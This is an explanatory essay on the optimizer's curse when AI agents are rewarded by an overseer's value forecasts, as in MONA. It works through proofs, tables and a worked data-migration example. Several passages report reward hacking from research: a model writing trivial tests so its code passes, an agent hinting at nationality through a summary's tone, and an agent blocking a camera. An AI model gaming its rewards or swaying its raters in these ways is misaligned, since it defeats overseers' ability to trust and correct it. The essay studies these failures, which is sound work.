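# The optimizer's curse when an agent is trained on an overseer's value forecasts

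## How an overseer's forecast becomes an agent's reward

The optimizer's curse is a selection effect in which the option with the highest estimated value turns out, on average, worse than its estimate, even when the person estimating has no tendency to exaggerate. Decision analysts know it from choices such as which project a firm should fund. It also arises when an AI agent is trained with rewards for actions that an overseer (a person, a group of people or another model) expects to turn out well. An agent that learns to take the actions the overseer rates highest will take some because they are good and others because the overseer overrated them.

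In reinforcement learning, an agent in some situation, called a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what it did. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high reward become more likely. Ordinarily, the algorithm maximizes the expected sum of the reward for the current action and all later rewards in the task, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still become more likely if it leads to reward later.

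### Rewarding the prediction instead of the outcome

This works well when the later rewards arrive soon and measure the right thing. Both conditions are harder to meet on long tasks. If an agent works for a day on a research problem and a grader looks only at the final result, the agent gets a single reward for hundreds of separate decisions, some of them made almost a day earlier. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, David Lindner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, described an alternative in which a judge looks at the agent's work after about an hour and rewards it according to how promising its approach seems, before anyone has a result.

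The main reason for doing this, ahead of speed, is to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens over several actions, using a two-step programming task. A language model first wrote tests for a problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It learned to write such tests because the reward for the code also reinforced the earlier step.

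Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. At each step the agent maximizes

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where s is the current state and a is the action. The first term, r^I, is the immediate reward for whatever the action achieves on the spot. The second, r^A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Nothing after the present step enters the sum, which is why the optimization counts as myopic. Any foresight has to come from the overseer. In the middle of a task the immediate reward is often zero, as Lindner pointed out to Filan, because the agent hasn't achieved the outcome yet, and then the overseer's estimate is all the reward there is. An approval reward, in what follows, is a reward for a single action that contains such a forecast of its later usefulness.

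The change worked as hoped in the programming task. Tests and code were scored the same way as before, but reward from the second step no longer flowed back to the first. The agent earned less measured reward and wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

MONA requires that approval not depend on what an action actually leads to. The overseer may think as long as they like about what will probably happen, but may not wait to see. Outcomes are the best evidence of whether an action was good, but a reward hack is also an outcome, so approval based on outcomes can reward the hack. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a task in which a model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In their data, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. When they computed approval for the summary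 by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, and the hints influenced the frozen model's decisions. In the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the whole task and gives the final reward as approval, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The rule still leaves a lot of freedom in how the overseer gives approval. A very cautious overseer could approve only of steps that would help the overseer finish the job personally, but then the agent could never follow a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect a looser construction to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The overseer predicts how useful an action will be, assuming the agent will carry on with the task, but doesn't observe what the agent does next. The argument for this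 is that judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one. Approval in this form is a value forecast, a number fixed in advance for how good an action will turn out to be.

If the overseer's forecasts are perfect, the agent loses nothing by being short-sighted. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval, r^A, equals the expected future reward under the best possible continuation, then an agent that maximizes r^I + r^A one step at a time behaves optimally over the whole task. This is because the immediate reward, r^I, plus the best achievable expected future reward is the quantity that an optimal policy maximizes at every step.

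Real overseers fall short of that, and the rewards used in training often only approximate even their ratings. People are too slow to rate every action in a long training run, so developers train a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings and supplies the reward in their place. Most chatbots have been trained in a similar way. Lindner told Filan that current training on human feedback is in a sense already MONA, because it typically optimizes one response at a time.

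*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested learned approval in one of the original environments, a small grid where an agent should push a box into a hole but can also block a camera and score twice. Heath replaced exact approval with two classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behavior and the other the probability of hacking, and used the difference between them as the reward. The best run showed no hacking, but its intended-behavior rate was only 11.9%, against 99.9% with exact approval. Classifier errors shouldn't be blamed for the whole gap, because that run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The lack of hacking may also reflect the agent's failure at nearly everything, which left it little chance to hack. The pilot is still a concrete example of a setup where the perfect-forecast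 guarantee no longer applies because a learned evaluator supplies the approval.

### A data migration

In an invented example, an agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. The agent proposes three next steps. For each one, the overseer estimates the chance, in percentage points, that the migration will finish by Monday with every record intact if the agent takes that step and then continues as it usually would. None of the steps achieves anything by itself, so r^I is zero and the overseer's estimate is the entire reward.

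| Proposed next step | True value μ | Forecast V | Forecast error V − μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse the migration on a copy of the data | 68 | 64 | −4 |
| Write a script that compares old and new records | 62 | 59 | −3 |
| Start copying the largest table at once | 56 | 70 | +14 |

The true value, μ, is the expected value that someone would assign to the action if they knew everything about both databases and the agent's habits and had unlimited time to analyze them. Nobody in the company has access to this column. The true value also differs from the outcome, since a migration that begins with a rehearsal still fails 32 times in 100. Such a failure would be bad luck rather than evidence of a bad forecast.

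The overseer writes down the value forecast, V, before the outcome is known, and the forecast error is V − μ. If the same overseer scored the same step many times, on different days and with different notes, the average error would be the bias and the scatter around that average would be the noise. If the overseer always forgets that customers keep editing their records while the agent copies the table, the forecast for copying at once has an upward bias. If the overseer skimmed that proposal on a busy afternoon and would have given it 55 the next morning, most of the +14 is noise. You can't tell from a single score whether an error is mostly bias or mostly noise. A forecast is unbiased if its error averages zero for each action before any selection.

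A fixed reward model usually gives the same input the same score every time, but it still has noise from the choice of ratings used to train it. A different batch of ratings would have produced a model with different errors. When an agent trains against one frozen reward model, these errors persist just as a bias would, so a step the model overrates stays overrated however often the agent proposes it.

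Let σ be the standard deviation of the overseer's forecast error, and let τ be the standard deviation of true values across the actions the agent might propose. For the migration, suppose σ and τ are both 10 points and the true values average 60. The overseer's errors are then about as large as the real differences between the actions. This overseer is a mediocre forecaster, though perhaps not an unusual one when predicting how a whole weekend of work will go.

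### Why training leaves the errors in place

Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually correct the 14-point overestimate, though the initial optimism would do some harm first. The agent would start many migrations by copying the large table, 56% of them would succeed, and its estimate for that step would gradually fall to match. After 400 such migrations, the observed success rate would typically be within two or three points of 56%.

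Under MONA, that comparison never happens. The overseer rates the step 70, and the agent receives a reward of 70. If records go missing on Sunday night, the reward for Saturday morning's decision doesn't change. Repeating the step doesn't correct the error either, because the overseer misjudges it in the same way and gives the same reward.

This is a deliberate consequence of the rule against outcome-dependent approval. If the check that every record arrived intact relies on the agent's own comparison script, an agent optimizing for the final outcome has a reason to write a lenient script, just as the programming agent had a reason to write trivial tests. The measured success rate would rise while records went missing. Feedback from outcomes would correct the overseer's honest mistakes, but it would also reward this hack, so MONA excludes it.

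The overseer can still work harder on the forecast before giving the score. Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible sources of approval. They also allow the agent to explain its action first, but they warn that explanations may make it easier to win approval for a bad step. The overseer can and should also know how earlier migrations went. But if the results of the agent's own actions feed back into its scores, approval begins to depend on outcomes again. Better forecasting makes σ smaller but seems unlikely ever to make it zero.

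A score can also be too high because the agent influenced the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approval for the present step, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will lead to good results. The optimizer's curse can occur without any such influence. In the migration, the agent described its three proposals honestly, the overseer read them in good faith, and one of the overseer's forecasts happened to be 14 points too high.

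### Two ways to select on the score

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n. The agent samples n candidate actions, the overseer scores each one, and the agent takes the action with the highest forecast. Here n is 3, and the agent starts copying the largest table. Best-of-n only selects among the sampled actions and leaves the agent's policy unchanged.

Reinforcement learning reaches the same result by changing the policy. If the agent at first proposes the three steps equally often, its average reward is about 64.3. A standard training update raises the weight of actions with above-average reward and lowers the weight of those with below-average reward, in proportion to the gap. Copying the table at once is 5.7 points above the average, the rehearsal is 0.3 below and the comparison script is 5.3 below. After enough updates, the agent copies the table at once nearly every time. If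 the reward were the true value, which averages 62, the rehearsal would be 6 points above the average and copying at once 6 points below, so the updates would favor the rehearsal instead.

Both procedures use V, not μ. The numbers in the table are made up, so they can't show how often an overrated step wins or by how much the overseer typically overrates the winner. To work those out, it's better to set aside the μ column, which the company never had, and use only what the overseer and the agent can see, which is three unbiased forecasts, the highest of them 70. How good should we expect the step with the forecast of 70 to be?

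## Why the highest forecast overstates its own value

If the highest forecast is 70, the option with that forecast is probably worth less than 70, because of the optimizer's curse. Several people noticed the effect before it had a name. In 1974, for instance, K. C. Brown pointed out that firms' revenue estimates look too optimistic for the investment projects they adopt, because firms don't adopt the projects with low estimates. Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named the effect and proved it in general in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

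### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an overseer forecasts the values of n actions. Let i* be the action with the highest forecast and j the action with the highest true value. The overseer can see which action is i* but not which is j. The theorem is that if every forecast is unbiased, the average of V_i* − μ_i*, the selected action's forecast error, is at least zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the proof in one line:

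V_i* − μ_i* ≥ V_i* − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j

The left and middle expressions contain the same forecast, but the middle one subtracts the true value of the best action. This is at least as high as the true value of the selected action, so the middle expression is no larger than the left. The right expression subtracts the same true value as the middle one, but from the forecast for the truly best action. That forecast can't exceed the highest forecast, so the right expression is no larger than the middle.

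The expression on the right is the forecast error of one particular action. The true values determine which action that is, regardless of the forecasts, so its error averages zero. The selected action's error is always at least as large, so it averages zero or more.

In the data migration, the overseer gave its highest forecast, 70, to copying the largest table at once, which was actually worth 56. The best step was the rehearsal, which was worth 68 but forecast at 64. The three expressions are therefore 70 − 56 = 14, 70 − 68 = 2 and 64 − 68 = −4, in descending order as expected. The last is negative because the overseer underrated the rehearsal this time, but over many scorings its underestimates and overestimates of the rehearsal would cancel.

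The forecast error for the selected action i* need not average zero, because i* depends on the errors. Copying the table at once is selected mostly on days when the overseer overrates it. If the overseer scored that action on a hundred different days, the errors could average zero over all hundred and still average well above zero over the days when it had the highest forecast.

The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, independent or equal in size. It allows the average overstatement to be exactly zero in a special case, but Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) prove in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* that the average is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of selecting an action other than the best one.

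### How large the effect is

The expected disappointment depends on how the errors are distributed. In the simplest case, all n actions have the same true value, and the overseer's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The action with the largest error then has the highest forecast, and the expected disappointment is the expected value of the largest of the n errors.

The largest of n draws is below some number v only if all n draws are. If a single draw is below v with probability F(v), the largest is below v with probability F(v)^n. For two or more draws, this distribution lies further to the right than that of a single draw, and its average for standard normal draws is κ_n. For two draws, κ_2 is easier to find because the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The average of the two draws has mean zero, and the distance between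 them has mean 2/√π, or about 1.13, so κ_2 is half of that, about 0.56.

| Number of actions n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ_n | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.74 | 2.51 |

Suppose n actions have equal true values and the forecast errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The expected disappointment is then κ_n σ, where κ_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal draws. When σ is 10 points, an overseer who compares three actions will overrate the winner by about 8.5 points on average, and one who compares ten will overrate it by about 15. The disappointment grows slowly after that, and going from ten actions to a hundred adds less than one standard deviation.

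Smith and Winkler remark that equal true values are in one respect the worst case, because even perfect forecasts couldn't distinguish the actions. If one action is clearly better than the rest, it usually has the highest forecast because of its true value, and its own forecast is unbiased. They illustrated this with three actions whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The disappointment figures in their article were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader spotted the problem, which they attributed to an error in their simulation model.

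| Spacing Δ | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of selecting the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The general pattern holds, but the effect fades much more slowly than the article suggested. At Δ = 1 the disappointment is 0.54, well over twice the published figure. The published numbers almost exactly match the average of V_i* − μ_j, the middle expression in the proof, which subtracts the true value of the best action instead of the true value of the selected one. Ben-Haim's notes reprint the original page, so the wrong numbers are still circulating.

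In the migration example, the true values of 56, 62 and 68 are 6 points apart, which corresponds to Δ = 0.6 in this table when errors are 10 points. If the overseer rescored the three proposals many times, the winner's forecast would be about 7 points too high on average, and the rehearsal would win 59% of the time. The 14-point error in the example was larger than average, but not extraordinary.

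### Errors that the forecasts share

These figures assume that the errors are independent, which is often unrealistic. Forecasts of several ways to develop an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil it holds. Likewise, if the overseer misjudges the state of the company's old database, the forecasts for all three migration steps will be off in the same direction.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the overestimate with two actions of equal true value, where each forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount c. If the errors are independent, at least one forecast is too high 75% of the time. The selected forecast is c too high in those cases and c too low in the rest, so the average overestimate is c/2. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both forecasts are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero. Negative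 correlation increases the average overestimate, and when the correlation is perfectly negative, one forecast is always too high and the overseer always selects it.

Only the differences between the forecasts' errors affect which action is selected, because an error they all share shifts every forecast equally. If every pair of normal errors has the same correlation ρ, the part that varies from action to action has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), and disappointment for equal true values falls from κ_n σ to κ_n σ√(1 − ρ). With three actions and a correlation of one half, it falls from 0.85σ to 0.60σ. A shared error can still make all the forecasts badly wrong in any one decision, but it doesn't raise the selected forecast on average.

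### When true values also vary

An agent that samples its proposals will usually come up with some good ones and some poor ones. Suppose the true values are independent normal draws with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the overseer's errors are again independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each forecast is then the sum of the mean, the action's real departure from the mean and the overseer's error. Since the last two are independent, the forecasts have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the highest of n forecasts averages

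m + κ_n √(τ² + σ²)

Part of that excess over m is real and part is error. When σ = τ, the real departure and the error have exactly the same distribution, so each accounts for half of the excess on average. In general, for normal variables, the error's expected share is its share of the variance, σ²/(τ² + σ²). Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give the equivalent formula for the expected true value behind a forecast. The forecasts for the other actions have no bearing on this share, since both the errors and the true values are independent. Multiplying the average excess by the error's share gives the expected disappointment:

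κ_n √(τ² + σ²) × σ²/(τ² + σ²) = κ_n σ²/√(τ² + σ²)

The rest, κ_n τ²/√(τ² + σ²), is how much better the selected action really is than average. If τ is zero, the formula for disappointment reduces to κ_n σ, the result for equal true values. If σ is small compared with τ, disappointment is roughly κ_n σ²/τ, so halving the overseer's errors cuts disappointment to about a quarter.

With ten actions, m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the highest forecast averages 2.18. The action with that forecast has an average true value of 1.09, so the average disappointment is also 1.09.

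For the migration, where σ and τ are both 10 and the true values average 60, the highest of three forecasts averages about 72, while the true value of the step with that forecast averages about 66. The highest forecast that weekend was 70, 10 points above the mean. Half of that excess should be error, so the best estimate of the value of copying the table at once is 65, though its true value was 56. The Bayesian remedy, shrinkage, replaces every forecast with an estimate of this kind.

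### Winner's curse, postdecision surprise and regression to the mean

The optimizer's curse takes its name from the winner's curse in auctions. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) traces that idea to three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who claimed in 1971 that oil companies had earned unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases year after year. Each company based its bid on its own estimate of a tract's value. Even if the estimates are right on average, a company tends to win the tracts it has overestimated.

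The overestimate can be large. In Kagel and Levin's laboratory auctions, each bidder received a private estimate that was equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed distance of the item's real value. The highest of four such estimates is too high by 60% of that distance on average, and the highest of seven by 75%. In an earlier classroom experiment that Kagel and Levin describe, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) had MBA students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8.00. The average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 too high, even though the average estimate was only $5.13.

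It is harder to establish whether oil companies made this mistake. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) found that average profits were negative in early offshore auctions with seven or more bidders, which looks like the winner's curse. But Kagel and Levin report that Hendricks and his coauthors preferred another explanation, that firms had allowed for the effect correctly but expected fewer rivals than they faced.

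An auction in which many people estimate the worth of the same item is mathematically the same as a choice among several actions with equal true values. But a bidder sees only one estimate and has to infer from winning that the others were lower, whereas an overseer comparing an agent's proposals can see every forecast. A bidder also pays a price based on the estimate, so overestimating costs money, while an agent that picks one of three equally good steps because of an inflated forecast loses nothing.

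Postdecision surprise, a term Smith and Winkler take from Harrison and March (1984), is the realized outcome of a selected option minus its estimate, so it includes luck. Suppose the agent copies the large table at once, and the overseer counts a successful migration as 100 and a failure as 0. With a forecast of 70, the surprise is +30 if the migration succeeds and −70 if it fails. If the chance of success is 56%, the average surprise is −14, which is the forecast error with its sign reversed. Nobody could tell from a single outcome that the forecast was 14 points too high. The optimizer's curse is the claim that selection makes the average surprise over many decisions negative.

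Regression to the mean is even closer to the optimizer's curse, because it supplies the error's share in the formula for normally distributed values. A forecast of 70 points to a true value of about 65 even if the overseer scored only one step and had nothing to select from. But regression also raises low forecasts, so a forecast of 50 points to a true value of about 55, and the overestimates and underestimates cancel over all the steps an overseer scores. Selecting the highest forecast upsets this balance because the selected forecasts are mostly high. If the best of three forecasts were only 55, the overseer should still expect the step to turn out slightly better than its forecast. The optimizer's curse also doesn't require a population of actions with a mean to regress to, since the theorem holds for any fixed set of true values, including three that are identical.

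### Telling selection apart from bias

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of the gap between forecasts and outcomes for chosen options comes from selection, rather than from excessive optimism, the usual explanation. They used 5,610 California highway construction contracts from between 2000 and 2014. The state's transportation department usually takes the lowest bid. For the department, each bid is an estimate of what the work will cost, and the lowest is likely to be an underestimate. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion, and the projects cost $27.65 billion, about 11% more.

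The method relies on the 131 projects that attracted a single bid. No bid was chosen over another on those projects, so any average gap between the bid and the final cost has to be bias. The gap was modest, and the model removes it by raising each bid by about 2.7%. When the model is applied to all the contracts, bias accounts for an estimated 24% of the overrun and selection for 67%, with 9% unexplained. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0 to 45% for bias and 49 to 82% for selection. The split also depends on single-bid projects being like the others, and a contractor without competitors may well bid differently. Still, the method would have to be badly wrong for selection to be unimportant here.

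In one data set simulated for the same analysis, bias caused 44% of the disappointment, but a standard regression using only the selected options attributed all of it to bias. If a company audits an overseer by comparing forecasts with results only for the steps its agent took, the overseer will look more optimistic than they are. Telling that overseer to take a few points off every forecast would bring forecasts closer to results on average, but it wouldn't change which step gets the highest forecast.

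### Disappointment and regret

It would be easy to read all this as an argument against choosing the action with the highest forecast. That doesn't follow, because disappointment compares the selected action with its own forecast, and what matters for the quality of the choice is how it compares with the other actions. Regret, the true value of the best available action minus that of the selected one, measures this. (Ben-Haim uses the word "regret" for disappointment, which invites confusion.)

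In the earlier example, the three actions have true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. Disappointment is highest at Δ = 0, where it is 0.85, and regret is zero because the actions are equally good. At Δ = 1, disappointment falls to 0.54 and average regret rises to 0.32. At Δ = 2, average regret falls to about 0.16 because mistakes are rare, although each one loses more value.

In the example with ten actions and normally distributed true values, the best true value averages 1.54 when τ = 1. An agent guided by forecasts with σ = 1 gets 1.09 on average, so its regret is 0.45, less than half its disappointment. An agent that picked at random would average 0, so the forecasts provide about 71% of the gain that perfect forecasts would, despite being badly inflated.

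| Forecast error σ (n = 10, τ = 1) | Highest forecast | True value of selected action | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 0.85 |

An overseer's forecasts are still useful when their errors are twice as large as the real differences between actions. The selected action's forecast averages 3.44 and its true value only 0.69, so the forecast greatly overstates the action's value, but the action is still much better than a random pick. In this model the selected action's expected advantage over a random one, κ_n τ²/√(τ² + σ²), is positive for any finite σ as long as the actions differ at all, and it grows as the agent considers more candidates. This result assumes that the errors are normal and equally large for every action, and it can fail when some forecasts are much noisier than others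 or when the errors have heavy tails.

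## When forecast errors lead to worse choices

Choosing the action with the highest forecast can do worse than choosing at random. This can happen if the overseer judges some actions much less reliably than others, or if an overseer with a good record on past actions misjudges the kind of action that now gets the highest forecast. If the errors are independent of the actions' true values but occasionally enormous, choosing the highest forecast can do little better than choosing at random, and searching through more actions eventually makes the choice worse.

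### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

Suppose an agent can choose among ten familiar actions, each with a true value of 1, and ten unfamiliar ones, each with a true value of 0. The overseer's forecasts are unbiased, with independent normal errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the familiar actions, which the overseer has seen many times, and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar action has the highest forecast about 63% of the time, even though every familiar action is better.

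The 63% comes from comparing the ten unfamiliar forecasts with the best familiar one. Since κ_10 is 1.54, the best familiar forecast averages 1 + 0.2 × 1.54, or about 1.31. A single unfamiliar forecast falls below 1.31 with probability 0.905, so all ten do with probability 0.905^10, or about 0.37. In the other 63% of cases, at least one is higher. The best familiar forecast varies around 1.31 with a standard deviation of about 0.12, but averaging over its whole distribution changes the result by less than half a percentage point.

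The selected action is worth 1 if it's familiar and 0 if it isn't, so its true value averages 0.37. A random pick from the twenty would average 0.5, so this agent would do better to ignore the forecasts entirely. The problem gets worse as the agent considers more actions:

| Actions of each kind | Chance that an unfamiliar action has the highest forecast | Average true value of the selected action |
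|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 100 | over 99% | under 0.01 |

With one action of each kind, the familiar one usually has the higher forecast. But with n of each kind, the best unfamiliar forecast grows like κ_n and the best familiar one only like 1 + 0.2κ_n, so the unfamiliar actions catch up. From seven of each kind upward, choosing the action with the highest forecast is worse than choosing at random. In practice, there may also be more unfamiliar actions than familiar ones, because there are more untried ways to do a job than tried ones. If the agent proposes thirty unfamiliar actions alongside the ten familiar ones, an unfamiliar action has the highest forecast about 94% of the time.

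The example is somewhat unfavorable to the unfamiliar actions because they are all equally bad. Suppose instead that their true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as large as that of the overseer's errors. Some are then much better than any familiar action, a high forecast is partly a sign of this, and the selected action is worth a little under 1.2 on average. So a noisy forecast isn't a reason to avoid an action. The harm comes from comparing noisy and reliable forecasts as if they were equally reliable, when the actions with noisy forecasts are mostly worse and differ little in value.

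*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a stranger example, in which making the overseer more accurate leads to worse choices. True values are standard normal. The overseer's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary actions, meaning those within one unit of the average, and are zero for all others. The forecast is unbiased for every action. But an action with a true value above 5 turns up about once in 3.5 million tries, while an ordinary action with a forecast above 5 turns up about once in 190. The actions with forecasts above 5 are therefore nearly all ordinary, and their true values average about 0.36. If the overseer's errors had a standard deviation of 2 for every action, that average would be about 1.2.

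As the threshold rises, the gap widens. With equal errors, the expected true value behind a forecast is a fifth of the forecast, so it rises without limit, but with perfect accuracy about exceptional actions it can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues give this second limit as 0, but it is 1 because the best of the ordinary actions need the smallest error to reach a very high forecast. Accurate forecasts for the best actions are of little use if the overseer can't tell those actions apart from badly overrated mediocre ones.

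### Errors with heavy tails

Goodhart's law is that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four kinds, two of which can arise from selection alone. One of these, regressional Goodhart, leads to the optimizer's curse because selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

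In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus normally distributed noise. They note that a high proxy value still goes with a high goal value, only a less extreme one. This reassuring result depends on the noise being normal, or at least having a light tail.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a very light tail. If a normal error is more than 4 standard deviations above its mean, the chance that it is more than 5 above is less than 1%. So when value and error are both normal, a very high forecast most likely comes from a fairly high value combined with a fairly large error, because an error large enough to produce the whole forecast by itself would be extremely rare.

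With heavy tails, a very high total of value and error is no longer most likely to be a combination of the two. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that Kwa and Thomas later developed into their paper, considers value and error with densities proportional to exp(−√|x|). A very high total is then either almost entirely value or almost entirely error, with equal probability. If the error has a slightly heavier tail than the value, error becomes more likely to be the source as the total rises, and at extreme totals it almost certainly is.

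The next table compares two overseers whose errors both have a standard deviation of σ = 1. True values are standard normal. The first overseer's errors are normal. The second's follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same σ, and the chance of an error larger than x falls roughly as 1/x³.

| Forecast at least | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
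|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 3.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |

At low thresholds, the overseer with heavy-tailed errors leads to slightly better choices, because most of their errors are smaller than the other overseer's. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen action peaks and then falls back toward zero, which is the average over all actions. About one in 16 of this overseer's forecasts reaches 2, and about one in 900 reaches 6. An agent that searches until it finds a forecast of at least 6 gets an action worth 0.56 on average, compared with 1.37 if it stops at the first forecast of at least 2. The extra search makes the choice worse, even though every forecast is unbiased and the errors are independent of the true values.

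Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens in general under the following assumptions:

- True value and error are independent, and the true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If you add two independent errors, the chance that the sum exceeds x becomes twice the chance that a single error does, as x grows. In other words, when the sum is huge, one of the two errors is responsible.
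- The true value has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some p > 1, t^p × P(μ > t) / P(error > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these assumptions, the expected true value of actions with forecasts of at least t returns to the overall average:

E[μ | V ≥ t] → E[μ] as t → ∞

The proof goes through the ways an action can get a forecast of at least t. Its true value might be close to t, but as t grows this becomes far less likely than an error of that size, because the value has the lighter tail. The value and error might both be moderately large, but that requires two unlikely events at once. A very negative true value is also unlikely, and the error would have to be even larger for the forecast to reach t.

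That leaves actions with ordinary true values and an error of about t. Among these, a better action needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same forecast, but this hardly matters in a heavy tail. With the Student t errors in the table, an error above 100 is 97% as likely as one above 99. An action worth 0 is therefore almost as likely as an action worth 1 to get a very high forecast, so the forecast no longer separates them.

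The opposite is true if the error's tail is light enough, meaning that P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for independent errors and true values with no upper bound, the expected true value then rises without limit. Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if the true values have an even heavier tail. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the two then exchange roles in the theorem, so a very high forecast reflects value rather than error. This might describe an agent searching for research ideas, if a few are worth thousands of times more than the rest.

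"Catastrophic Goodhart" is their name for the case where the average true value falls all the way back to what it would be without optimization. One commenter on the post objected that a result no worse than not optimizing is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model completely losing an old skill when it learns a new one. I think the commenter has a point about the name, but an agent that searches through thousands of plans and ends up with an average one still has a serious problem.

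There is little evidence so far on whether real forecast errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two fairly small open reward models. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards mostly looked normal or otherwise light-tailed, though Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring token sequences also found no enormous rewards. But these tests measured rewards rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Forecasts on a fixed scale, like the percentages in the data migration, can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, since no error can exceed 100 points.

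The reassuring theorem requires error to be independent of true value, as well as light-tailed. Other researchers have seen true quality fall as optimization against small reward models continued, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and value explains it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. With independent errors, the average true value of the chosen actions can fall back to the overall average but not below it. It can fall below only if the overseer overrates bad actions more than good ones.

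Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out what happens when value and error are jointly normal with covariance c. For a high threshold, the expected true value is approximately the threshold multiplied by

(τ² + c) / (τ² + σ² + 2c)

With c = 0, this is the value's share of the variance, as before. If σ is less than τ, the fraction is always positive, so selection still helps. If σ is greater than τ, a sufficiently negative covariance makes the fraction negative. Take τ = 1, σ = 2 and a correlation of −0.8, so that c = −1.6. The fraction is then −0.6/1.8, or −1/3, and an action with a forecast of 3 has an expected true value of −1. The actions with the highest forecasts are then the worst on average, even without heavy tails. The forecasts are no longer unbiased for each action, because the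 overseer systematically overrates poor actions.

### Accurate on the past, wrong where the optimizer goes

An overseer with this kind of bias can still have an excellent track record if the actions they misjudge were rare in the past. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting failure extremal Goodhart. Selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where its relationship to the goal may differ from the one people observed under ordinary conditions. In one version, which they call model insufficiency, someone fits a simple rule that works well enough only over the usual range. For example, a straight line may fit the data closely there because the curvature is small, but be very inaccurate further out. In the other version, a change in regime, the relationship is different in the extreme region. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

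*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as the system scales up.

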